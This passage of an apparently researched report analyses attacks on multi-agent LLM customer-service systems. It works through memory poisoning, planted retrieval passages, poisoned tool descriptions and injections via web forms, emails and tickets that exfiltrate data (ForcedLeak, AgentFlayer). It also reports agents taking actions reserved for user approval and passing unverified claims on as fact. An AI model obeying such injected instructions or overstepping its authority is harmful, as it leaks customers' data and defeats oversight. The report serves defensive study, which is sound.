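An agent's own summaries are the least obvious route, because nobody outside the company writes them directly. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from October 2025, demonstrates memory poisoning on a travel assistant that the researchers built with Amazon Bedrock. The assistant could book trips and read web pages. At the end of each session, a model summarised the conversation, and Bedrock stored the summary. The attack works in five steps:

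1. The attacker hides text in a web page about national parks and persuades a user to give the assistant the link.
2. The assistant fetches the page and answers normally, because the hidden text is aimed at the summary and has nothing to do with the user's question.
3. When the session ends, the summarising model receives the conversation, including the page. Forged markers in the hidden text make part of it look like instructions from the developer.
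4. The model copies the attacker's instructions into the summary under an invented heading.
5. Days later the user returns to book a flight, and Bedrock adds the stored summary to the assistant's system instructions. The assistant books the flight and also sends the details to the attacker's server.

The text gains authority between sessions, because it first reaches the assistant as part of a stranger's web page and later as part of the assistant's standing instructions, which outrank the user's. The user sees nothing wrong in either session.

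Unit 42 showed that the attack is possible but gave no success rate, and it tested with Guardrails, Bedrock's optional filter, switched off. Amazon considers such attacks easy to mitigate with Guardrails and Bedrock's other built-in protections. That may be true of this attack, but the text filters Nasr and colleagues tested did badly against attackers who could adapt.

Bedrock typically keeps a separate memory for each user, so the poisoned summary harmed only the user who had opened the link. Separate memories would protect the retailer less, because its attacker may be the user. Suppose a customer writes that a manager has approved a refund for his kettle. If the front agent records this in the case notes as a fact, the refunds agent may read it next month with no sign that the customer was the only source. The customer can do this without forging markers or including an instruction. Bedrock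 can keep memories for up to 365 days, and other decisions may depend on such a note by the time anyone finds it.

### Remedies against a passage without instructions

The planted kettle review from the worked example is hard for any defence to catch because it is fluent, on topic and contains no instruction for a detector to find. Simple defences do little against such passages. When Zou and colleagues reworded each question before the search, the attack's success rate fell only from 97% to 87%, and removing duplicate texts made no difference.

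Dahal and Xiong tried detectors that flag odd patterns in the similarity scores, such as one passage scoring far above the rest. On HotpotQA, these caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage but none of 96 with five, presumably because the five planted passages score alike. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence made it endorse the false answer more often when one passage was planted, in 61% of cases instead of 35% on HotpotQA and in 55% instead of 42% on NQ.

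Controlling which documents may enter the store or be used to answer a given kind of question (curation) worked much better. He tested a filter that pushed passages out of the results if their documents were not on an official list. It cut the attack success rate from 15.7% to 2.3% and raised correct answers to the attacked questions from 42% to 86%. In that setup, the filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on other questions, but a variant reduced it by 32 percentage points.

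The filter checks passages against the list without assessing what they say, so an attacker can't get a passage through by rewording it. With He's full defence on, even attackers who knew how it worked got none of their passages into the model's context. The filter would fail if someone with a stolen staff account could edit both a listed document and the list, or if a listed supplier's manual contained the false claim.

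A strict list should also shut out genuine policies that nobody has registered yet. He tested this with a real amendment, and the system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly. Besides the passages, the system kept a graph of facts that a model had extracted from the documents. The filter didn't cover the graph's descriptions, so the amendment's wording and some of the planted claims still reached the model. If the retailer curates its documents, it has to apply the same rule to every summary or index that software derives from them.

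A provenance label leaves the passage in place and identifies its source, such as a customer review. He cites an experiment in which credibility labels reduced another attack's success rate from 89.2% to 45.7%. Attacks still succeeded because the model can rely on a passage despite its label. The retailer would do better to have ordinary software use the labels to choose what to search, so that refund questions search only the policy documents and product questions search the reviews as well.

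Access control at retrieval determines which passages an agent may read on a customer's behalf. Its main use is protecting confidentiality, which is how *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) classes one such system. It can also keep one customer's poisoned ticket out of another customer's answer, but it doesn't stop the kettle review, because everyone is allowed to read reviews.

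Dahal and Xiong adapted two existing defences that cross-check several passages. KeywordAgg has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. TrustRAG removes suspicious passages and settles remaining conflicts partly by using what the model learned in training. With one planted passage on NQ, KeywordAgg reduced endorsement of the false answer from 42% to 20%, and TrustRAG reduced it to 7%. With five, the model endorsed the false answer in 57% of the cases with a clear verdict under KeywordAgg and 3% under TrustRAG. TrustRAG may achieve this partly through vague answers, since the judging model couldn't classify 139 of its 200 answers to ordinary NQ questions as correct or incorrect.

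TrustRAG's advantage probably wouldn't carry over to the retailer, because a model can learn many facts in training but not one shop's refund window for kettles. Counting sources is risky too, because the refund window may appear in a single policy document while an attacker can post several reviews. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) describes an attack designed for this situation. Some of its planted passages support the false answer in different words, and others reinterpret the evidence for the true answer.

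Checking claims against one authoritative record avoids the problem of numbers, but the record has to cover what the attacker lies about. He compared claims in the graph with a table of 145 official entries and found no measurable effect. Most of the planted claims were about when a rule applied, not its value, and the check did not remove the planted passages.

He also had a model check each sentence of an answer against the source it cited. This reduced the attack success rate largely by making the system refuse 69% to 80% of the attacked questions, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 58 to 74 percentage points. An answer based on the kettle review would pass even a perfect check of this kind, because the answer would match its source.

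The retailer can protect its refund window fairly well, because it sets the rule and can name the document that contains it. It has no such document for questions that only customers or suppliers can answer, such as whether a kettle starts to leak after a few months.

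## Tool calls: descriptions, arguments and results

The fake review about kettle refunds can mislead the policy agent, but that agent can't spend the retailer's money or send anything out of the company. To do either, an attacker needs to get some agent to call a more powerful tool. When an agent calls a tool, its model reads the tool's description, writes the arguments (the values the tool needs, such as an order number or an email address) and then reads the result. An attacker who can influence any of these texts may be able to change what the tool does or what the agent does next.

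### Poisoned descriptions

Suppose the retailer gives its messaging agent a parcel-tracking tool from an outside supplier, so that receipts can include a delivery date. An attacker at the supplier has added a sentence to the tool's description, claiming that tracking works only if a copy of every receipt is sent to a certain address. The harness puts this description in the messaging agent's context window on every run, even when the tool isn't used. When the front agent next requests a receipt, the messaging agent calls the retailer's email tool and adds the attacker's address. The tracking tool never runs, and the log contains only an ordinary email call.

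The security company Invariant Labs named this attack tool poisoning. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often it works. They used language models to help write 1,348 test cases based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, then checked the cases by hand. (The paper's breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.) Each case paired an ordinary user request with one extra tool whose description contained a malicious rule. An attack counted as successful if the model wrote a call to a legitimate tool that would carry out the malicious action.

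The average success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%. It ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning switched off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The kind of rule also mattered:

| What the poisoned description does | What it could do at the retailer | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Changes an argument in a call the user wanted | Add the attacker's address to a receipt | 46.7% |
| Offers the function the user wants, but demands a different call first | Require a customer's record before tracking a parcel | 36.7% |
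| Poses as a background check that must precede other calls | Require a customer's record before any email | 26.7% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that changing an argument works best because the model still calls the tool the user asked for, and only one value is wrong.

Models almost never refused, presumably because sending an email or reading a file is not harmful in itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the rule. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool directly. The researchers didn't count these calls as successes because they aren't stealthy, but they would still send data to the attacker's server. The success rates therefore understate how often the descriptions influenced the models.

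The paper concludes that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the evidence is mixed. Switching on reasoning raised the attack success rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in each of four Qwen3 models. Size had no consistent effect. With reasoning on, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%. A weak model may also resist an attack only because it can't follow a complicated rule, which would not make it a safer choice for the retailer.

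These models are now old. Anthropic reports low attack success rates for Claude Opus 5, but it tests for instructions hidden in tool results, so its figures don't settle how current models would handle malicious instructions in tool descriptions. An attack's success in one place is a poor guide to its success in the other. When Wang and colleagues put attacks written for tool results into descriptions, almost none worked on Qwen3-8B (0.1% with reasoning on, against 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions). They think this is because a result is the newest text in the context window, while a description is one of many and needs to specify when its rule applies and why.

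One proposed defense is to scan tool descriptions for suspicious commands. That should catch crude attacks, but legitimate descriptions also contain commands, such as an instruction to look up the order before issuing a refund. The retailer could have an employee read each description, then block any later change until someone has read the new version. Dividing the tools among specialists also helps, because the refunds agent has no tracking tool and so never reads the tracking tool's description.

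### Arguments that the software accepts

An attacker who can't change a tool's description may still influence the arguments an agent passes to it. The security company Tenable (2025) demonstrated this on a booking agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's low-code product for making agents. A prompt injection led the agent to call its ordinary update tool and change a price from $1,000 to $0. The tool accepted the change because zero is a valid number and the agent had permission to edit the field. A rule that prices must match the catalogue would have stopped the call.

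The same thing can happen at the retailer if a customer asks about someone else's order and the front agent copies the order number into its request to the orders agent. If the lookup software returns any order the agent requests, the customer gets a stranger's address. The software should take the customer's identity from the login and return only that customer's orders, whatever number the model writes.

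Other attacks use arguments that the software should have rejected. Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* describes a review of how about 300 official MCP servers communicate with the databases and services behind them. The company found vulnerabilities in three: the servers for the database system Apache Doris, for Apache Pinot and for a database service from Alibaba. The Doris server checked users and validated queries but still had an SQL injection flaw. The Pinot vulnerability scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. The flaws also included missing authentication and data that the software exposed without authentication.

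Parameterised queries are a known fix for SQL injection and work even when an attacker has tricked the model that writes the value, but they don't stop the model from submitting a correctly formatted order number that belongs to the wrong customer.

### Results that contain instructions

Any tool that returns text written by outsiders, not just knowledge-base search, can return an attacker's instructions. When the orders agent looks up a record, for example, it reads customers' delivery instructions and couriers' remarks together with private data.

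Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes a demonstration attack on the service desk of the software company Atlassian. Researchers from the security company Cato Networks submitted a support ticket containing instructions as an anonymous outsider. When a support engineer asked an AI model to process the ticket, the model read it through Atlassian's MCP server, followed the instructions using the engineer's permissions, and wrote internal data back into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

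The danger in this demonstration came from combining tools, none of which was dangerous alone. A support agent has to read tickets, look things up and write replies. Private records can leak when the result of a tool that reads them enters the context window of a model that also writes the arguments for a tool that sends replies. Removing either the agent's access to secrets or its ability to send text out of the system would prevent the leak.

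### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The most dangerous combination of capabilities for an agent is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. If an agent has all three, an attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this theft.

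Meta's Rule of Two, from October 2025, extends this idea to actions other than theft. Its three properties are processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent should have no more than two of these in one session unless a person supervises it or some other reliable check validates its actions.

The Rule of Two covers refund fraud because paying a refund changes something in a sensitive system, but the trifecta doesn't, because a customer who lies about a cracked kettle doesn't need to steal data. However, an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that only reads customers' messages and writes case notes can record a false claim.

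The retailer might think it meets both standards because it has divided the properties among specialists. The policy agent reads reviews, the orders agent holds private data, and the messaging agent sends email. But each agent also receives messages from others:

| Agent | Properties from its own tools and inputs | Properties it gains through messages |
|---|---|---|
| Front agent | Untrusted content, replies to customers | Private data from the orders agent |
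| Policy agent | Untrusted content, if the store includes reviews | More untrusted content from the customer |
| Orders agent | Private data, some untrusted content | More untrusted content from the customer |
| Refunds agent | Payment system, power to pay | Untrusted content from the front agent and case notes |
| Messaging agent | Sends email | Private data and untrusted content from the front agent |

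Once we count messages, the front, refunds and messaging agents each have all three properties under the Rule of Two. An attack on the pipeline could go like this:

1. A stranger posts a kettle review containing a false rule that the details of every damaged order must go to an outside warranty address.
2. The policy agent retrieves the review and includes the rule in its answer to the front agent.
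3. The front agent gets the customer's name, address and order from the orders agent, as it would for any refund.
4. The front agent asks the messaging agent to send these details to the warranty address, and the messaging agent does so.

The stranger never contacted the orders agent or the messaging agent. To apply either standard properly, the retailer has to treat agents connected by messages as one system.

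Limiting what the messages can contain weakens the connection. If the policy agent could return only a number of days, the stranger's email address would never reach the front agent. But the review could still make the policy agent return 365 instead of 30, so a narrow format blocks this command but not a false answer. Starting each agent in a new session doesn't fully break the connection either, because the case notes carry text from one session to the next.

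The Rule of Two may be too strict for customer service. The retailer has to read strangers' messages, consult private records and pay refunds, and a human check on every $48 refund might cost more than the fraud it prevents. Under its current approval limit of $200, no one supervises smaller refunds. The rule also allows other reliable checks, such as ordinary software that compares the refund amount with the order, but that wouldn't catch a false claim of damage.

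### ForcedLeak in Salesforce Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, found a way to make one of these agents leak data through a public web form. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a security-forum repost of Noma's September 2025 report. The form, Web-to-Lead, collects details from potential customers, or leads, such as website visitors and conference attendees. Its description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, more than enough for instructions.

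The attack began only when an employee asked the agent to check the submitted lead and answer the person's questions. The agent retrieved the record, followed the instructions in the description field, and searched the customer database for the email addresses of other leads. It then added an image to its reply and put those email addresses into the image's web address, so loading the image sent them to Noma's server.

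Salesforce limited which websites images could come from, but one of the approved domains had expired, and Noma bought it for $5. Leaving the expired domain on the list was an ordinary security mistake, and Noma says the theft would have been impossible without it. Willison's *ForcedLeak* describes the attack as a classic case of the lethal trifecta. A review of the agent's tools can easily miss that images can carry data out, because displaying an image doesn't look like sending a message.

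Noma stole email addresses in a demonstration and argued that an attacker could also obtain sales plans, internal communications and records of past contacts. It reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce regained control of the expired domain. It also released patches that stop agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses, according to a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products.

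That closed the route Noma had used, but it didn't stop agents from following instructions entered in a form. Claw Times, a little-known news site, reports that Capsule Security disclosed another prompt injection flaw in Agentforce in 2026. Salesforce said it had fixed the specific scenario and now requires a person to confirm agents' email actions by default, which is the kind of supervision the Rule of Two calls for.

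### A customer-service agent in Copilot Studio

Zenity, another company that sells security for AI agents, attacked an agent that started without an employee's involvement. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how its researchers built a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. Microsoft had presented McKinsey's agent as a leading example of the product. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right employee.

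The researchers first emailed the agent and got it to reveal the names of its knowledge sources and tools. In a second email, they told it to send back the contents of a file listing which employees were responsible for which customers. In a third, they told it to fetch customer records with its Salesforce tool and send those too. The agent emailed everything to them without anyone at the company clicking on anything.

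The copy's file had only about 10 rows, though Zenity says the agent could leak about 100 at a time. The records came from Zenity's own setup, so the demonstration exposed no real McKinsey customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes the report as sobering, despite an admitted instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many exaggerate. SecurityWeek reports that more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that interact with the internet have been found, but that figure doesn't show how many have similar tools or could be attacked this way.

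Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. After the fix, the original emails no longer worked. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a classifier that blocks prompt injections. Zenity expects other wordings to get past it.

A related flaw appeared within a year. According to Claw Times, Capsule Security found that text submitted through a SharePoint form could make a Copilot Studio agent leak data. Microsoft patched this in January 2026, but Capsule later reported that the patch didn't fully prevent the leak.

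Zenity advises companies to specify which email addresses may trigger an agent. That works for an internal assistant, but a retailer's customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. Restricting where the agent can send information would be more useful. Salesforce's check on web addresses does this for images, and it works regardless of how an attacker words the instructions. For email, the retailer's software could send receipts only to the address on the customer's account, so the messaging agent never chooses a recipient. An attacker who takes over the account could still change that address.

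### Protocol pivots

In October 2026, several news outlets reported that flaws in MCP software could let an attacker's instructions pass from one agent to another and reach a company's internal systems. Independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin had found the flaws over five months. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged vulnerabilities.

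Mohiuddin calls the technique protocol pivoting. Writing under his first name, Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, describes it as a sequence:

1. An agent reads content that contains an injected instruction.
2. The instruction leads it to use an MCP tool on an internal service.
3. The agent delegates a task to another agent over A2A, and the second agent trusts the request because of who sent it.
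4. The second agent deals with an outside service in the first agent's name.

Someone who checks only the MCP traffic or only the A2A traffic could miss the connection between the steps. But the document, a June 2026 draft, proposes the pattern for further analysis and reports no test of the full sequence. Mohiuddin had tested his scanning tool only on servers built to contain the flaws. The October reports describe successful demonstrations on real organisations' systems, but the published details concern a simpler problem.

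That problem is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly, such as a database inside the company's network. In OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), Google describes the flaw in its MCP Toolbox, which connects agents to databases and other services. An attacker could supply a path that led to a redirect, and the software followed the redirect without checking whether it pointed to an internal address. Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10. Its fix checks addresses against lists of permitted and forbidden ranges and rejects an unsafe base address when the software starts. Rapid7's flaw scored only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

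One way to tell an ordinary software flaw from semantic manipulation is to ask whether the attack would work if a person typed the argument with no model involved. The Toolbox attack would, since according to Google's description either an attacker or a malicious prompt could supply the path. The model is only another way in, which matters when the attacker can't reach the tool but can write something an agent will read. But Tenable's $0 price attack exploited no faulty code and depended on persuading the model to use its legitimate access.

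Other advisories from 2026 describe similar flaws in MCP connectors:

- OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026) covers a Toolbox function that requested any web address it received and could leak its access credentials. Its severity was 8.4.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-11720* (2026) covers another Toolbox flaw, rated 9.3, in which a path argument could change the address the tool was supposed to use.
- A security bulletin from IBM explains that its MCP gateway checked a tool's address only when someone registered the tool. An attacker with a basic account could later make the same name point to an internal system. IBM rated this 7.7.

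Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He seems right about how the instruction gets in and spreads. But calling it prompt injection can obscure that the request forgery itself has a conventional fix, which a company can apply without making its models better at recognising attacks.

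Suppose the retailer's policy agent could fetch suppliers' web pages through a connector with the Toolbox flaw. A link planted in a product description might lead the agent to send a request to the retailer's payroll server. If the connector checked every destination, including redirects, it would block that request even if the description deceived the agent. But it would still fetch a supplier's page from a permitted address, and that page could contain a false warranty.

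## Handoffs: what is lost or altered when one agent briefs another

The retailer's refunds agent acts on the front agent's wording rather than the customer's, so a payment can go wrong even if every tool works and the knowledge base is clean.

Suppose a customer wants his money back for a $48 kettle that arrived 45 days ago, 15 days outside the refund window. He writes that a manager promised him an exception by phone. The front agent has no way to check this, but it asks the refunds agent to pay $48 and adds "refund approved". The refunds agent pays, and the payment software allows it because the amount is below $200.

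### What a handoff has to preserve

The receiving agent needs to know the task, the constraints on it, the source of each claim and the person served. In the example, most of this disappeared:

| What the refunds agent needs | What the front agent knew | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the retailer owes the customer $48 | Pay $48 |
| Constraints | 30-day limit, with exceptions only if a manager agrees | Nothing |
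| Source of the claim | The customer says a manager approved, and nobody has checked | "Refund approved" |
| Person served | The logged-in customer who placed the order | An order number |

The customer may well be telling the truth. The handoff is unsafe either way, because the refunds agent can't see that there is anything to check. (Whose permissions apply after a handoff is a separate problem of delegated authority.)

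*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying company agents, addresses this with a standard handoff form. The form has separate fields for verified facts, unverified hypotheses and known gaps in the evidence, and it names who owns the decision. The kettle's price would go in the first field and the manager's promise in the second. The form makes the distinction hard to forget, but the model filling it in can still put the promise in the wrong field.

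Models do make this mistake. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) examines messages in which one agent makes an unverified claim that a request is authorised. Summarising agents stated the claim as fact in 10% to 13% of 60 summaries. When models compressed similar material into memory notes, they did so in 36% to 90% of notes, depending on the model. The retailer's case notes are therefore probably a bigger risk than its live handoffs.

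In the kettle example, the front agent's model dropped the words that mattered, without anyone interfering with the message. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss and distinguishes it from tampering, in which someone deliberately changes a requirement. Both can lead to the same wrong payment, but they need different remedies. A form with the right fields may reduce loss, but a well-made forgery can fill in those fields too. Signatures can stop forgery, but they don't restore anything the agent left out before sending the message. A dishonest customer can also profit from loss without tampering, by making a false claim and hoping that a summary drops "the customer says".

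### Facts that don't reach the agent that decides

*Governance at the Boundary* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested how often policy-relevant facts survive handoffs in a simulated bank. The agents had to check customers' identities and look for signs of money laundering. One design used a single agent. Another used a fixed three-stage pipeline in which each stage saw only the previous stage's summary. The third used an orchestrator that assigned work to subagents and saw only their written reports.

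The table shows how often a fact an agent discovered was lost over two handoffs. The single agent was given the same tasks with no handoffs.

| Design | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 (0%) | 0 of 27 (0%) |
| Fixed pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Orchestrator and subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

The zeros are guaranteed, since a single agent has no handoff at which to lose anything. The 85% comes from only 26 cases with one 32-billion-parameter model, and the other model lost almost nothing. The agents also did the overall job badly, handling only 8 of 596 cases fully within policy, so the study provides little evidence about a system that works. Li and Wang caution that they haven't shown the effect in the most capable models or outside banking, and that better handoff instructions might reduce it.

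Their most useful finding for the retailer is that lost facts caused errors in both directions. The bank's agents failed to escalate a case when the missing fact was a warning sign, and escalated needlessly when it was a finding that cleared the customer. At the retailer, if the orders agent's report omits that a replacement kettle has already been sent, the refunds agent compensates the customer twice. If the report omits a manager's genuine approval, an honest customer gets nothing. In both cases, one agent loses the fact and another makes the wrong decision.

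### Restrictions that disappear or lose their force

A handoff can keep every fact but drop the restrictions on how the next agent may use them. For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios, some in customer support, in which a conversation contained both useful facts and restrictions such as "do not include in the final report". A model judge then scored how well the facts and the restrictions each survived a summary, from 0 (gone) to 1 (intact).

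With GPT-5-mini, restrictions scored 0.95 in ordinary handoffs and 0.69 when the summary was limited to 25 words. Facts scored at least 0.99 in both cases. Two other models lost more of the restrictions, and a flagship model scored 0.53 for restrictions and 0.98 for facts at 25 words. Relabelling restrictions as instructions made no consistent difference, which suggests that models don't lose them simply because they treat them as background.

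The wording of a restriction strongly affected what the next agent disclosed. The figures below are disclosures of protected information out of 48 attempts, counted by matching exact phrases and known alternatives.

| Restriction that came with the information | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A polite request not to disclose it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
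| A statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If a customer mentions that the kettle is a surprise present for someone who shares her email account, the front agent should tell the messaging agent not to name the item. A note that the order is sensitive would probably not be enough.

The researchers also tried attaching to each fact a list of who may see it. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek then disclosed nothing in 48 attempts each. But the lists came from the researchers' answer key, and when they reversed the entries, disclosures returned to 44 and 38, the same as with no restriction. So such a list helps only if it is filled in correctly. A handoff can also be safer than direct access. A single GPT-5-mini agent that saw the whole conversation, including the restrictions, disclosed the information in 20 of 48 attempts, compared with 2 for an agent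 that received it in a handoff with an explicit restriction.

Sometimes a handoff includes a restriction, but the next agent does not treat it as binding. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift, the loss of a constraint's "operational force" as agents summarise and delegate. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a reviewer who finds that a security approval is missing. The handoff describes the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent sends the document anyway.

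In tests by Sun and colleagues, light summaries weakened such a block in 25% of cases, and none led to a forbidden action. Ordinary handoffs weakened it every time, and 54% led to a forbidden action. The researchers then took 64 weakened handoffs and restored the full description of the block, stating that the action must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell from 85% to zero. In a separate test, an explicit instruction to stop also prevented them all, but stating only what was missing left the rate at 73%. The rates were high partly because the acting agent's instructions said that mere caveats were no reason to stop. Still, a real specialist agent may well read "manager approval pending" as a mere caveat, and is less likely to read "Do not pay until an employee confirms" that way.

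### Most constraints disappear at the first handoff

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. The researchers gave agents 600 office tasks, 80 of them in customer support. Each task required some preparation and reserved other actions for the user's approval. For example, an agent might have to prepare a batch of payments without issuing them, even though it had a tool for issuing them. The researchers ran the tasks with single agents, networks of peers, and hierarchies in which supervisors delegate to workers.

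Across five models, single agents took a reserved action in an average of 0.4% of tasks, peers in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed more tasks, 97.1% against about 86% for the others. The rate of unauthorised actions was 2.7% with one level of supervision and 19.8% with three. The retailer's front agent calls its specialists directly, so its pipeline is closest to the one-level hierarchy.

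More than 70% of losses happened at the first handoff, regardless of the number of levels. Extra levels mainly added agents that could act on a request whose constraints had already been lost. To find lost constraints, the retailer should therefore start with the front agent's first message to each specialist.

A more capable model didn't solve the problem. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role, it lost or weakened the constraint in 44.7% of tasks across the multi-agent designs, the highest rate of any single-model team, but it rarely took a reserved action. When Sol led a hierarchy of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, the rate of unauthorised actions rose to 24.9%, compared with 1.0% for Sol in every role and about 9% for Nano in every role. Companies have a financial reason to build this mixture. Most of the unauthorised actions came from deeper hierarchies, and with one level the mixed team took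 them in 2.7% of tasks. Sol's high rate of lost constraints also complicates Li and Wang's suggestion that stronger models write better handoffs, although they measured lost facts, while this study used a model judge to score lost constraints.

Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In both, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a rule for every tool: allowed now, allowed after approval, or never allowed.

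- Under the first defence, the rules stay outside the chain of agents, and software checks each tool call against them. This reduced unauthorised actions for every set of models, blocked at most 3.5% of the calls the task required and changed the completion rate by at most 4.5 percentage points.
- Under the second, each handoff carries a copy of the rules, which agents may tighten but not loosen. This prevented all unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of required calls, because the delegating agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need and tightened the rules too far.

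The first defence clearly works better in these tests, but the retailer can't copy it unchanged. In *MasDrift*, the user's wishes define what is allowed. The retailer's user is a customer, who might write that he has approval for a late refund, and a check against his original message would accept that claim. The retailer has to take its refund rules from its own policy and use the customer's message only for what customers may decide.

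### Summaries of summaries

Errors can also build up over several handoffs. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) had agents pass a claim through five stages. The original meaning survived in 74.7% of outputs after the first stage and 62.7% after the fifth. As in *MasDrift*, the first step did more damage than any later one. The agents also added unsupported details, which accumulated across the stages.

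The retailer's case notes are especially exposed, because the front agent updates them after every contact and may base each new version on the last. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) studied how well six models passed on rules they had worked out for themselves. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and that loss disappeared when the models wrote each summary from the original record. The retailer could keep customers' messages and have the front agent write the notes from them each time. This would take more computing, and it wouldn't help if the first summary of a message already stated a claim as fact.

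### Interception between agents

Tampering requires some access to the messages. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) introduced the agent-in-the-middle attack, in which an attacker intercepts and rewrites messages to or from one agent. In a version tested in *To trust or not to trust* (2025), the attacker made the whole system refuse its task.

Encrypting the connections is often an incomplete defence. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the usual method, protects a message between two endpoints. But agents from different companies often communicate through a gateway or message broker, which decrypts each message and encrypts it again before passing it on. *MIRROR* (2026) notes that this intermediary has legitimate access to the plain text and can change it. In the paper's tests on an undefended chain of code-writing agents, the agent-in-the-middle attack succeeded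 every time.

An agent that receives a message usually can't tell who sent it. Agents' messages typically lack cryptographic authentication, according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so an agent may infer the sender from the conversation and from role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate. The A2A protocol lets companies sign agent cards, but Chen and colleagues note that it defines no such protection for the messages themselves.

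An outsider has little opportunity to intercept anything if all five of the retailer's agents run inside its own software. But if the retailer rents the messaging agent and reaches it through a broker, anyone who controls the broker could change the address on a receipt.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver detect changes made to a message after it was signed. The sender's software uses a private key, which is never included in any model's input, to compute a short string from the exact text of the message. The receiver's software checks the string with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a single character or signed with another key.

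A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the text is true or faithfully represents what the customer wrote. If the front agent's model writes "refund approved" and its software signs the message, the signature is valid even if nobody approved a refund. The signature may even make a false claim more likely to be trusted, if staff or other agents assume it means someone has checked the claim.

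The same gap exists in commerce. The Agent Payments Protocol uses signed records to specify what a shopper's agent may buy. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that text in a product description can lead the agent to buy something the shopper never intended, even though every signature is valid.

*MIRROR* proposes a way to detect changes to messages without managing keys. The sender transmits a fingerprint of each message over several routes, and the receiver accepts the message if most of the fingerprints match. This method, too, protects messages only in transit, and according to the paper, it doesn't help against a compromised agent.

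### An experiment that separates loss from tampering

*Signed but Not Safe* measures how much each kind of protection contributes. Its pipeline works as follows:

1. An orchestrator, the only agent that reads the user's request, writes a handoff.
2. A relay delivers the handoff to two workers and a merger.
3. Each worker proposes values for some of the settings the request leaves open.
4. The merger combines the proposals into a final decision, which the software carries out unless a check stops it.

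The 48 main tasks were invented requests about IT access, payments and suppliers. Each had three settings, two mandatory requirements and some preferences that conflicted with the requirements. One requirement was that a supplier's remote access must be off if a security review takes place. Every request also contained irrelevant sentences and a withdrawn rule that might confuse a model.

The researchers ran each task under five conditions. One had no interference, and in another the relay shortened the handoff to 120 words. The other three were attacks: the relay rewrote a requirement in transit, a worker received a false notice in a tool result that the requester had revised the requirement, or the merger received a note that the requirement was only advisory.

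They also compared several forms of handoff. The simplest was free text, and the next was a structured list of requirements in JSON, with or without a second model to check the decision. In the most elaborate, which they call a manifest, the orchestrator copies the exact sentence behind each requirement from the request and translates it into a formula that software can test. Ordinary code discards any quotation that isn't in the request and, in the signed version, signs the list. Software then tests the merger's decision against every formula. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision also fails, the system takes no action.

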